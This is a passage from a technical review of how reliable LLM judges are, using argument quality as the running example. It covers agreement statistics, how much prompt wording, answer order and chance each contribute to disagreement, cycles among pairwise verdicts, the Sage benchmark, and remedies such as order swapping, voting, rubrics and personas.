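The correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, so one would expect some larger values even if every judge ignored length. Better answers may also tend to be longer, and a fair judge would then show a positive correlation. A mistake in the calculation could explain such uniform results. For example, if the analysis swapped the lengths along with the answers but not the verdicts, any real effect would cancel out. The released data should make this easy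 to check.

### Why raw agreement and kappa are so far apart

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to agreement by chance. For the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement was 84.9% and kappa 0.511. They treat the labels A, B and Tie as roughly balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third. The standard formula then gives

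κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

so chance accounts for only about 8 of the 34 points. To reduce 84.9% to a kappa of 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which is impossible with balanced labels.

Most of the rest probably comes from ties. The raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Judges that rarely recognise a tie would often disagree with people on those pairs, which would lower their kappa. Results on RewardBench, which has no ties, support this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 95.6% and a chance level of 50% imply a kappa of 0.91, close to the published 0.898.

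Kappa is still the better measure, but the gap mostly shows that the judges handle ties differently from people. This also matters when judging arguments, since the crowd workers declared far more ties than Llama-70B did.

### Separating wording from chance

Suppose two judges each choose argument A half the time across different wordings of a prompt. The first chooses at random on every run. The second always chooses A under half of the wordings and always chooses B under the rest. Repeating one prompt would reveal the first judge's randomness but make the second look perfectly reliable.

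In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) give formulas for distinguishing such judges. They test every wording *k* in both orders *o*. *P*<sub>ko</sub> lists the probability of each verdict for wording *k* in order *o*. *P*<sub>k</sub> averages these probabilities over the two orders, *P*<sub>o</sub> over the wordings, and *p̄* over both. ‖…‖² is the sum of a list's squared entries.

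| Source of disagreement | Formula, averaged over wordings and orders |
|---|---|
| Wording | ‖*P*<sub>k</sub> − *p̄*‖² |
| Order | ‖*P*<sub>o</sub> − *p̄*‖² |
| Interaction (order matters more under some wordings) | ‖*P*<sub>ko</sub> − *P*<sub>k</sub> − *P*<sub>o</sub> + *p̄*‖² |
| Chance on each call | 1 − ‖*P*<sub>ko</sub>‖² |
| Total | 1 − ‖*p̄*‖² |

The first four add up to the total, which is the probability that two verdicts differ when each uses a newly chosen wording, order and random draw.

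Suppose a judge compares the camera argument with the crash figures and never declares a tie. Under the first wording, it chooses the crash figures 90% of the time when they come first and 70% when they come second. Under the second wording, the rates are 60% and 20%. The overall average is 60%. The wording averages are 80% and 40%, so wording contributes 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The order averages are 75% and 45%, so order contributes 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. The interaction adds 0.005, because order matters more under the second wording, and chance adds 0.35. The total is 0.48, which matches 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²).

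In practice, researchers must estimate these probabilities from a few calls, and this makes wording look more important than it is. Even if two prompts have exactly the same effect, four runs of each will often give different counts. With *K* wordings and *R* calls for each combination, the simple estimate of the wording effect is too high on average by

(*K* − 1) / (2*KR*) × (chance component)

Feng and colleagues correct for this by measuring agreement only between different calls. As a check, they labelled identical prompts as different wordings, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls each, the simple method estimated an effect of 0.041 for Qwen3.6-27B, while the corrected method estimated −0.005.

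### More repeatable, more dependent on wording

The correction matters most when the temperature changes. Feng's team gave Qwen 40 general comparisons, each in 48 wordings and both orders, with four calls per combination.

| Component for Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each call | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording, simple estimate | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
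| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 |

At temperature 0, Qwen almost always repeated its verdict, but its dependence on wording was nearly five times as large as at temperature 1. The simple estimate missed this increase because its error shrank as the real effect grew. The error was 0.043 (47/384 × 0.354) at temperature 1 and below 0.001 at temperature 0. Gemma4-31B's dependence on wording also increased, but by much less. Both increases appeared again on new comparisons and new wordings.

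The temperature formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge favours A by 0.5 under one wording and B by 0.5 under another. At temperature 1, it chooses A 62% of the time under the first wording and 38% under the second. At temperature 0, it always chooses A under the first and B under the second. The judge's preferences are the same at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 all of the disagreement comes from the wording. A developer who uses only one prompt at temperature 0 would not see this disagreement.

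Better repeatability can also lead to more ties. Feng's team combined four verdicts at a time, using two wordings, each with the answers in both orders. Qwen's verdicts split two to two in 19.1% of cases at temperature 1 and 38.8% at temperature 0. Across five collections, Qwen chose the answer shown first all four times in 905 of 929 such splits at temperature 0, so swapping the answers revealed its position bias but did not produce a winner.

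Lowering the temperature reduced Qwen's estimated accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if a split counts as no verdict, but raised it by 8.0 points if a coin toss decides each split. Neither change was clearly different from zero on these 40 comparisons, but the tie rule alone shifted the estimated effect by almost 10 points.

Repeatability can also fall while accuracy rises. When Gemma reasoned before answering, the chance component rose from 0.013 to 0.093 on 32 comparisons, but its combined verdicts were somewhat closer to the correct answers on average.

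None of these comparisons involved argument quality. Ocampo and colleagues report no results for swapped pairs or for equivalent wordings of the same prompt, so their data can't show how much of a judge's disagreement about arguments comes from each source.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

A model can repeat its own scores almost perfectly and still agree only weakly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari had two small models score 300 general answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their average scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

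Agreement between different models has the same weakness. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' errors in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with each other at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781 but with the human consensus at only 0.524 to 0.597, so their agreement with each other was misleadingly high. Their agreement with the human consensus was not unusually low, since the two human raters had reached only about 0.59 with each other before settling their differences.

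Questions with known answers allow a clearer test. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the AIME mathematics competition. For each question, a student had drawn 50 answers at temperature 1. Ding then tested whether the most common answer was more likely to be correct when a larger share of the answers agreed with it.

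In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with an error rate of 52% over all GPQA cases, so strongly agreed answers were only slightly more likely to be correct. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent, but when its answers did agree strongly, they were wrong less often (36%). Across all models and prompts, agreement correlated modestly with correctness (0.20 to 0.59).

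For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave confidently wrong answers to every student who tested it. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, but part of the agreement between students' results came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. With so few questions, the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

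A smaller test on three Claude models gave a similar result. Opus 4.7 agreed with itself most often, but its highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also tended to choose the same wrong option, much as the judges in Kohli's jury shared errors.

These models were answering questions, not judging arguments. A judge choosing between two arguments will agree with itself even more easily, since at least half of its verdicts must match the majority. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus cut the number of answers per question from 50 to about 20, with the same error rate.

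## Whether a judge's verdicts fit together

A judge can give the same verdict every time it compares the same two arguments and still contradict itself across different pairs. If it prefers argument A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. This property is called transitivity. If it prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle.

### Three arguments in a circle

Suppose a judge compares three arguments for speed cameras: the Elm Street story, the crash figures from twelve streets, and a reply to objections about cost and privacy. Each is best on a different dimension.

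| Argument | Logic | Rhetoric | Dialectic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Figures | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reply | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the judge picks whichever argument is better on more dimensions, the story beats the figures, the figures beat the reply, and the reply beats the story. The judge has applied the same rule each time, but no argument beats both of the others. In a knockout contest, the winner would be whichever argument was left out of the first round.

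The Bradley-Terry model hides this cycle. If the strengths are *s*, *f* and *r*, the probability of these three verdicts is

*s*/(*s* + *f*) × *f*/(*f* + *r*) × *r*/(*r* + *s*)

The model's probability for a particular cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, is highest, at 1/8, when all three arguments have equal strength. The fitted model then gives each argument a 50% chance in every pair, even if the judge has repeated the same cycle a hundred times. Ocampo and colleagues ranked arguments with this model, so their rankings can't show whether the verdicts contained cycles, but counting cycles in the raw verdicts would. Three comparisons without ties have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples on average.

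### How often cycles occur

Majority verdicts from people rarely form cycles, at least when the arguments differ clearly in quality. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected about 16 valid votes on each of 14,000 pairs of short arguments. The majority verdicts were transitive in 96.2% of the 892 triples they could check. They had chosen only pairs whose separate quality scores differed by at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the best and worst arguments in each triple were at least 0.4 apart, which makes cycles less likely.

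In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) had five workers judge each of 16,927 pairs of arguments on 32 topics. They then added the verdicts to a graph one at a time and discarded any that closed a cycle. On average, they discarded 35 of about 400 verdicts per topic without ties, and 132 of about 500 with ties. They conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict ranking if ties are forbidden, but this is true only after removing about 9% of the verdicts.

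Ties can make judgments intransitive because small differences add up. A reader may notice no difference between A and B or between B and C, but notice the larger difference between A and C. A study of search results, *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), found that 96% of triples were transitive when crowd workers had to choose a winner, but only 32% of chains of ties were.

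The evidence on LLM judges comes from general answers and summaries. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers from sets of three models. They averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of requests when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every set, close to the rate for coin tosses. Position bias explains some of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts, but others occurred on requests where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts.

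Non-transitive verdicts can also affect leaderboards that rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When Xu's team used each of 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. Sampling error could explain part of this, since it can reverse the order of closely matched models. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting Bradley-Terry strengths raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964.

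Gupta and Kumar (2026) warn in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that low average rates of cycles hide how many articles have at least one. They had four judges compare the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 news articles. Depending on the judge, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 50% of articles had at least one. Much of this gap arises because eight summaries make 56 triples, each of which could be a cycle. If cycles occurred independently, Llama-3.1-70B's rate of 0.8% would affect about 36% of articles, close to the 33% observed. Mistral-Small's rate of 4.1% would affect about 90%, but only 50% had a cycle, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. On its worst article, 30.4% of triples were cycles. Ranking methods that remove cycles did not consistently bring the results closer to human rankings.

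### When a score and a comparison disagree

A judge can also contradict itself by giving two arguments the same score and then preferring one when it compares them directly. A coarse scale makes this likely. Suppose the judge's probabilities for three possible scores are as follows:

| Argument | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4.3 |
| Reply | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.7 |

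The most likely score for both is 4, which suggests a tie, but the judge leans towards the figures and would probably choose them in a direct comparison.

A coarse scale does not so easily explain why a judge scores the story above the figures but then prefers the figures when comparing the two. Chance could explain it, since each score is a random draw. Comparing the arguments could also reveal a weakness that the judge missed when scoring them. For example, a story about one crash may seem like decent evidence until the judge sees figures from twelve streets.

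Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured both kinds of conflict on general answers. They counted a conflict between scores and comparisons if the answer with the higher score failed to win, or if answers with equal scores did not tie. On a five-point scale, this happened in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. People's judgments conflict in similar ways. In Toledo's data, the argument with the higher individual score lost the direct comparison in 25% of pairs. Part of that may be noise, because individual scores from two separate groups of raters correlated at only 0.53.

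To reduce these conflicts, Wang's team had the judge score on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, as in the last column of the table. Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate fell to 14.9%. For comparisons, they added up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders of the answers and chose the verdict with the highest total. The share of five-answer sets with at least one transitivity violation fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

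Most of the original violations came from ties, for example when a judge called A and B equal and B and C equal but preferred A to C. The ordinary method recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, so position bias could create such violations. The new method therefore removed many contradictions without necessarily making the judge better at recognising quality. Llama-3.1-70B's exact agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

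When scores and comparisons conflict, either could be right. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave both answers the same score out of 100 in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. Direct comparison then produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was 78.5% accurate, so the tied scores had hidden real differences. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* gave the two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet often named different winners when they repeated a comparison. Forcing a choice may have made these judges pick winners between answers when they saw little difference.

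The closest evidence for arguments is about replies to online hate speech. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that LLMs' agreement with people did not differ significantly between scoring replies and comparing them directly.

### Sage

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test of a judge's coherence that needs no human labels. It has 650 general questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability, while in the hard set all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question.

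Let *y*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the judge prefers answer *i* when it comes before answer *j*, −1 if it prefers *j*, and 0 for a tie. Local inconsistency, or intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order:

IPI = (1/15) Σ 1(*y*<sub>ij</sub> ≠ −*y*<sub>ji</sub>)

The global measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed:

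TOV = min Σ 1(*y*<sub>ij</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>ij</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the verdict that a given ranking implies, the sum covers all 30 verdicts, and the minimum is over all possible rankings. Sage averages each measure over all questions. The last column below shows a separate check, how often a judge's direct scores agreed with its comparisons.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | Scores match comparisons, hard |
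|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.08 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 4.35 | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 5.18 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 6.08 | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 6.36 | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 6.44 | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 | 6.57 | 31.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.70 | 41.5% |
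| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 7.76 | 40.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 7.69 | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 7.45 | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 7.87 | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.87 | 40.3% |

Every judge was much less consistent on the hard set. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on a quarter of the pairs when their order was reversed. Chance may account for some of this, since it judged each order only once.

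The global measure, TOV, is mostly a second count of verdicts that changed with the order, and it provides little information about cycles. Any ranking implies the same winner in both orders, so each pair that fails the local test needs at least one change to fit a ranking. TOV therefore can't be lower than 15 × IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, this minimum is 3.75, and the measured TOV is 4.08. Across all 13 judges, the minimum accounts for at least 89% of TOV on the hard set.

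The Sage team also tested 20 graduate students on 50 questions from each set. Their IPI on the hard set was 0.332, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which the team takes as evidence that human labels are an unreliable standard. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their score measures disagreement between people rather than a judge's disagreement with itself, which is what the models' scores measure.

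The team suspects that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, which it calls situational preference. To test this, it had a judge write one rubric (a list of criteria) for each question and use it for every pair. On the hard set, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. A fixed rubric seems to help a little, but this is weak evidence that changing criteria cause the inconsistency. Changing criteria should produce contradictions between pairs, and those do not seem to have fallen. If order changes made up at least 89% of TOV, as they did for the judges above, the fall in IPI alone should have lowered TOV by about 14% or more, rather than 11.0%. A comparison with rubrics written anew for each pair would show whether the improvement comes from keeping the criteria fixed or from having a rubric at all.

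Specialised training helped more. On the hard set, five of six judges trained for evaluation had an IPI 21% to 35% lower than the models they were built from. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, was 10% worse. The most consistent of the six, Skywork-Critic, still had an IPI of 0.440, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Panels of three models brought smaller gains on the hard set. A panel of strong models lowered IPI from its best member's 0.250 to 0.245, and a panel of weaker ones lowered it from 0.415 to 0.400. Debates between copies of one model, each with a different role, often raised IPI. Qwen3-4B's rose from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. Qwen3-30B's IPI after debate was 0.518, down from a starting figure of 0.649 but worse than the 0.413 it scored without debate in the main results.

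### Whether a cycle is always an error

A cycle need not come from noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them coherent. Suppose a judge uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- story, figures, reply
- figures, reply, story
- reply, story, figures

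The story beats the figures in two thirds of runs, the figures beat the reply in two thirds, and the reply beats the story in two thirds. The majority verdicts therefore form a cycle, even though the ranking in each run is consistent.

Chawla's team tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In each task, the models compared every pair of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. Suppose a judge has one ranking and its verdicts vary only through random noise. If it usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

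The team then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Leaving out a term for random answers, the formula is

P(*i* beats *j*) = Σ π<sub>k</sub> *g*<sub>ik</sub> / (*g*<sub>ik</sub> + *g*<sub>jk</sub>)

where π<sub>k</sub> is the share of choices that follow ranking *k*, and *g*<sub>ik</sub> is item *i*'s strength in that ranking. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Several rankings can therefore reflect mistakes as well as different values.

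Whether a cycle is an error also depends on what the prompt asks. If it asks only about local sufficiency, a cycle is hard to defend, because the story's appeal shouldn't count. If it asks about overall quality, the judge can choose its own weights, but any fixed set of weights gives each argument a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. With equal weights, the three speed-camera arguments all total 6 and should tie.

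A cycle on overall quality therefore means that the judge changed its weights, or used a rule such as counting the dimensions on which each argument wins. Changing weights may be reasonable when a reader gives an impression of two arguments, but it is a fault in an essay exam, where every student should face the same standard.

### Perfect coherence with the wrong criterion

Contradictions between a judge's verdicts can reveal errors without human labels. If six answers have a correct ranking, the correct verdicts must be consistent with one another, so a judge makes at least as many errors as its TOV. If such rankings exist for the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's TOV of 4.08 means that at least 13.6% of its verdicts there were wrong. TOV doesn't put an upper limit on errors, because a judge that exactly reversed the correct ranking would have a TOV of zero.

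A judge that always preferred the longer argument would also get perfect results on Sage, except perhaps when arguments were equally long, without assessing any of the reasons they gave. Swapping the order of the arguments would not change its verdict, and its verdicts would never form a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If it used word counts as its scores, they would always match its comparisons.

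More coherent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, Sage's two measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with error rates on LLMBar's adversarial questions and nearly 0.9 with those on RewardBench 2, another benchmark with reference answers. Weaker models probably both contradict themselves more and make more mistakes. But a capable judge can be coherent and still have a stable bias. A change that makes a judge more accurate can also make it less coherent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning made pairwise judging more accurate but less transitive.

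A judge that always picks the longer argument would give perfectly consistent verdicts, and comparing them with human labels might not expose the bias either. Chen and colleagues trained simple models that used only surface features of the text, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections. Padding the weaker of two arguments until it was the longer one would expose the bias, because the judge would then pick the weaker argument.

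## Which methods reduce bias and inconsistency

Padding a weak argument can expose a judge's bias towards length, but it doesn't remove that bias. Which remedy works depends on where the error comes from. Suppose a judge scores two arguments in the same prompt. The gap between their scores is then

gap = quality + position + belief + noise

Quality is the real difference between the arguments. Position is what the judge adds for an argument's place in the prompt, belief is what it adds for a conclusion it agrees with, and noise is the part that varies from run to run. Biases towards length or layout would be further terms that behave like belief, because they stay with the argument wherever it appears in the prompt.

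### What swapping and voting remove

Suppose a judge compares an argument against speed cameras with a slightly weaker one in favour of them. The argument against is better by 0.5 points. The judge adds 0.8 points to the argument in favour because it believes that cameras save lives, and 0.4 points to whichever argument comes first. Leaving out noise, the gap in favour of the better argument is

better argument first: 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.1

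better argument second: 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.7

average of both orders: 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

Averaging over the two orders exactly cancels the judge's position bias but does not change its belief bias. Before averaging, the judge was right in one order only because its position bias happened to offset part of its belief bias. After averaging, it always prefers the weaker argument.

The judge's belief about a conclusion should matter less when both arguments support that conclusion, since it then affects both in the same way. Ranking the arguments for cameras separately from those against them should therefore reduce this bias compared with ranking them all together. This is a prediction from the formula rather than an experimental result.

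Repeated voting reduces only the noise. Suppose belief makes a judge pick the weaker argument in 60% of runs. The probability that a majority of 11 independent runs picks it is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.75, with *k* running from 6 to 11

With 101 runs, the vote favours the weaker argument about 98% of the time. Voting makes the bias affect the verdict more often because it removes the random variation that sometimes produced the right answer. Averaging the scores of 11 runs would have the same effect, favouring the weaker argument about 80% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve.

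A stricter voting rule can still be useful when false alarms are the main problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automatic evaluators that monitor MagicSchool's classroom AI tools. At first only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The company then flagged a text only if it failed every one of several repeated runs, chose a suitable judge model for each evaluator, and softened the rubrics. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, the share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every serious failure the team had planted.

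These figures measure all three changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the voting rule alone. If a judge flags a harmless text at random in 10% of runs, three runs will all flag it only 0.1% of the time. But if the judge is biased against the text's style and flags it every time, requiring unanimity changes nothing. The rule also makes subtle faults easier to miss. A judge that detects an insufficient premise in 80% of runs would detect it in all three only 51% of the time. Russell's planted failures were egregious, and a judge is less likely to miss those.

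### Nine remedies on five judges

In April 2026, Soumik published a comparison of nine remedies on the same five judges and the same data. The data were general answers, not arguments, including 400 pairs from MT-Bench, with people's preferences as the reference, and 200 of LLMBar's misleading pairs. The figures below are simple averages over the five judges for the baseline and four of the remedies.

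| Method | Calls per pair | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Both orders, with a tie if they disagree | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric with five criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Rubric and reasoning, in both orders | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The combined method did best on MT-Bench, but its benefit depended on the judge. It raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but agreement changed by less than one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

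With 20 combinations of judge and remedy, a few could look significant by chance. Three improvements survive the correction for this, although in some places the paper reports only two. The third-smallest *p*-value, 0.0009 for Claude's gain of 7.3 points from step-by-step reasoning, is below the required 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. It is safer to say that Flash did about as well as Claude for a fifteenth of the cost than to conclude, as Soumik does, that it can outperform leading judges. Flash's best result was only 1.5 points above Claude's, and each has a margin of error of about five points.

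Judging in both orders lowered agreement on LLMBar for every model, and by 11 points for GPT-4o. The tie rule can explain this. Suppose a judge never declares a tie itself, is right in both orders on a share *a* of pairs, and changes its verdict on a share *d*. One of two conflicting verdicts must be right, so its expected accuracy is

one order: *a* + *d*/2

both orders, with a tie if they disagree: *a*

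GPT-4o's loss would then mean that it changed its verdict on about 22% of pairs when their order was swapped. The method records these pairs as ties, and LLMBar has no correct ties, so each one counted as an error. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, but the loss comes from treating disagreements as ties. A teacher who reads the tied essays personally would avoid this loss and learn which verdicts depended on order.

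The same study shows that a large bias can remain after a swap. Soumik gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while all the judges except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

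Position bias, by contrast, was never above 0.04. That figure may be too low, because the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie. Swapping the order of the answers addressed this small bias and changed the preference for formatting by at most 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The combined method raised Claude's to 0.73 but also brought Claude closest to human verdicts on MT-Bench, so better agreement with people doesn't prove that a particular bias has shrunk.

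Soumik recommends giving both texts the same formatting before the judge reads them. This would directly remove the bias caused by differences in layout, but none of the nine remedies included it.

### Several viewpoints and several ratings

Two studies tested remedies on actual arguments. *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (Jin, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MPAQ, a judge that rates each argument from several viewpoints. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, trained for two tasks. The model first proposes four personas suited to the argument. For an argument that people have a right to use cannabis, it proposed a legal scholar, a public health expert, a sociologist and an economist. It then takes each role in turn, gives a whole-number score from 0 to 9, and lists the argument's strengths and weaknesses. A small added network refines the whole number into a decimal between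 0 and 1.

The final score is the average over the personas. For the cannabis argument, the four scores were 0.804, 0.753, 0.782 and 0.712, which average 0.763. The human score was 0.755. Human scores in the two collections come from at least ten crowd workers per argument, who said whether they would recommend the argument to others.

| Judge, based on Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation on 5,300 arguments | Correlation on 30,000 arguments |
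|---|---|---|
| MPAQ with personas chosen for each argument | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| MPAQ with the same fixed personas for all | 0.533 | 0.634 |
| MPAQ without personas | 0.508 | 0.620 |
| CompAQA, an earlier method that compares pairs | 0.514 | 0.621 |

The personas improved the correlation slightly, by 0.02 to 0.03, and fixed personas produced most of that gain. MPAQ is still weak at separating arguments of similar quality. Within each quarter of the quality scale, its correlation with the human scores was only 0.23 to 0.35, although any judge's correlation would fall over such a narrow range.

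It is unclear whether the personas reduce bias. Every persona was trained to predict the same average human score, so nothing in training taught the "economist" to judge as economists do. The collections don't record the crowd workers' backgrounds, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the personas with real people. Averaging across the four personas should reduce errors that differ between them, but a bias common to all four would remain. The correlation with human scores would not reveal that bias if the crowd workers shared it.

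Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025), in *ConQRet*, asked a single judge to rate each argument on 15 dimensions, all defined in one prompt. They used the 320 arguments that Wachsmuth's experts had scored. The ratings varied substantially with the order of the dimensions, so the team ran the prompt with three orders and averaged the results. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

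| Rater | Overall quality | Average of the other 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, one dimension per prompt | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, all dimensions in one prompt | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5, average of three orders | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, average of three orders | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Averaging, which takes two extra calls, roughly doubled GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts. Some of the gain probably came from less noise, and averaging three runs in one fixed order would show how much. GPT-4o, now an old model, did better than the crowd workers, and its highest agreement was 0.57, on local sufficiency. The comparison with one dimension per prompt is less certain, because the single-dimension figures come from Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, who used only the arguments with unanimous expert scores. The comparison holds only if both studies used the same arguments.

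In a second experiment, Dhole and colleagues used longer arguments from the website ProCon.org and their sources. When GPT-4o judged quality directly, its alpha with human raters was 0.18. This rose to 0.40 when the model also had to rate the relevance of the sources and how well they supported the argument, and to 0.43 when it rated the relevance of each source separately. Looking at the evidence first seems to improve agreement with human raters, at least when the sources are available.

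The team then replaced some sentences with false ones that contradicted the sources. The judges could distinguish arguments with no false sentences from those with 5 or 20, out of an average of 32 sentences, but could not reliably detect smaller differences. Dhole and colleagues conclude that judges of this kind do not yet reliably assess either an argument's overall quality or how well its sources support it.

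### Moving judges towards a consensus

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use agreement between judges as a substitute. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a correction that brings each judge closer to the group average. They tested it on general answers from ten models, which also served as the judges.

The method adjusts Elo ratings. After a judge compares the answers of models *i* and *j*, the ordinary rule changes the rating of *i* as follows:

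new rating = old rating + *K* (*r* − *p*)

Here *r* is 1 if the judge prefers *i* and 0 if it prefers *j*, *p* is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and *K* sets the size of the change. UDA gives each comparison its own *K* and replaces *r* with a number *s* between 0 and 1. A small neural network calculates *K* and *s* from numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can take into account how closely the winning answer resembles the judge's.

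For example, suppose two models have equal ratings, so *p* is 0.5. With the usual *K* of 32, a win adds 16 points. If the network sets *K* to 16 and *s* to 0.7, the same win adds only 3.2 points.

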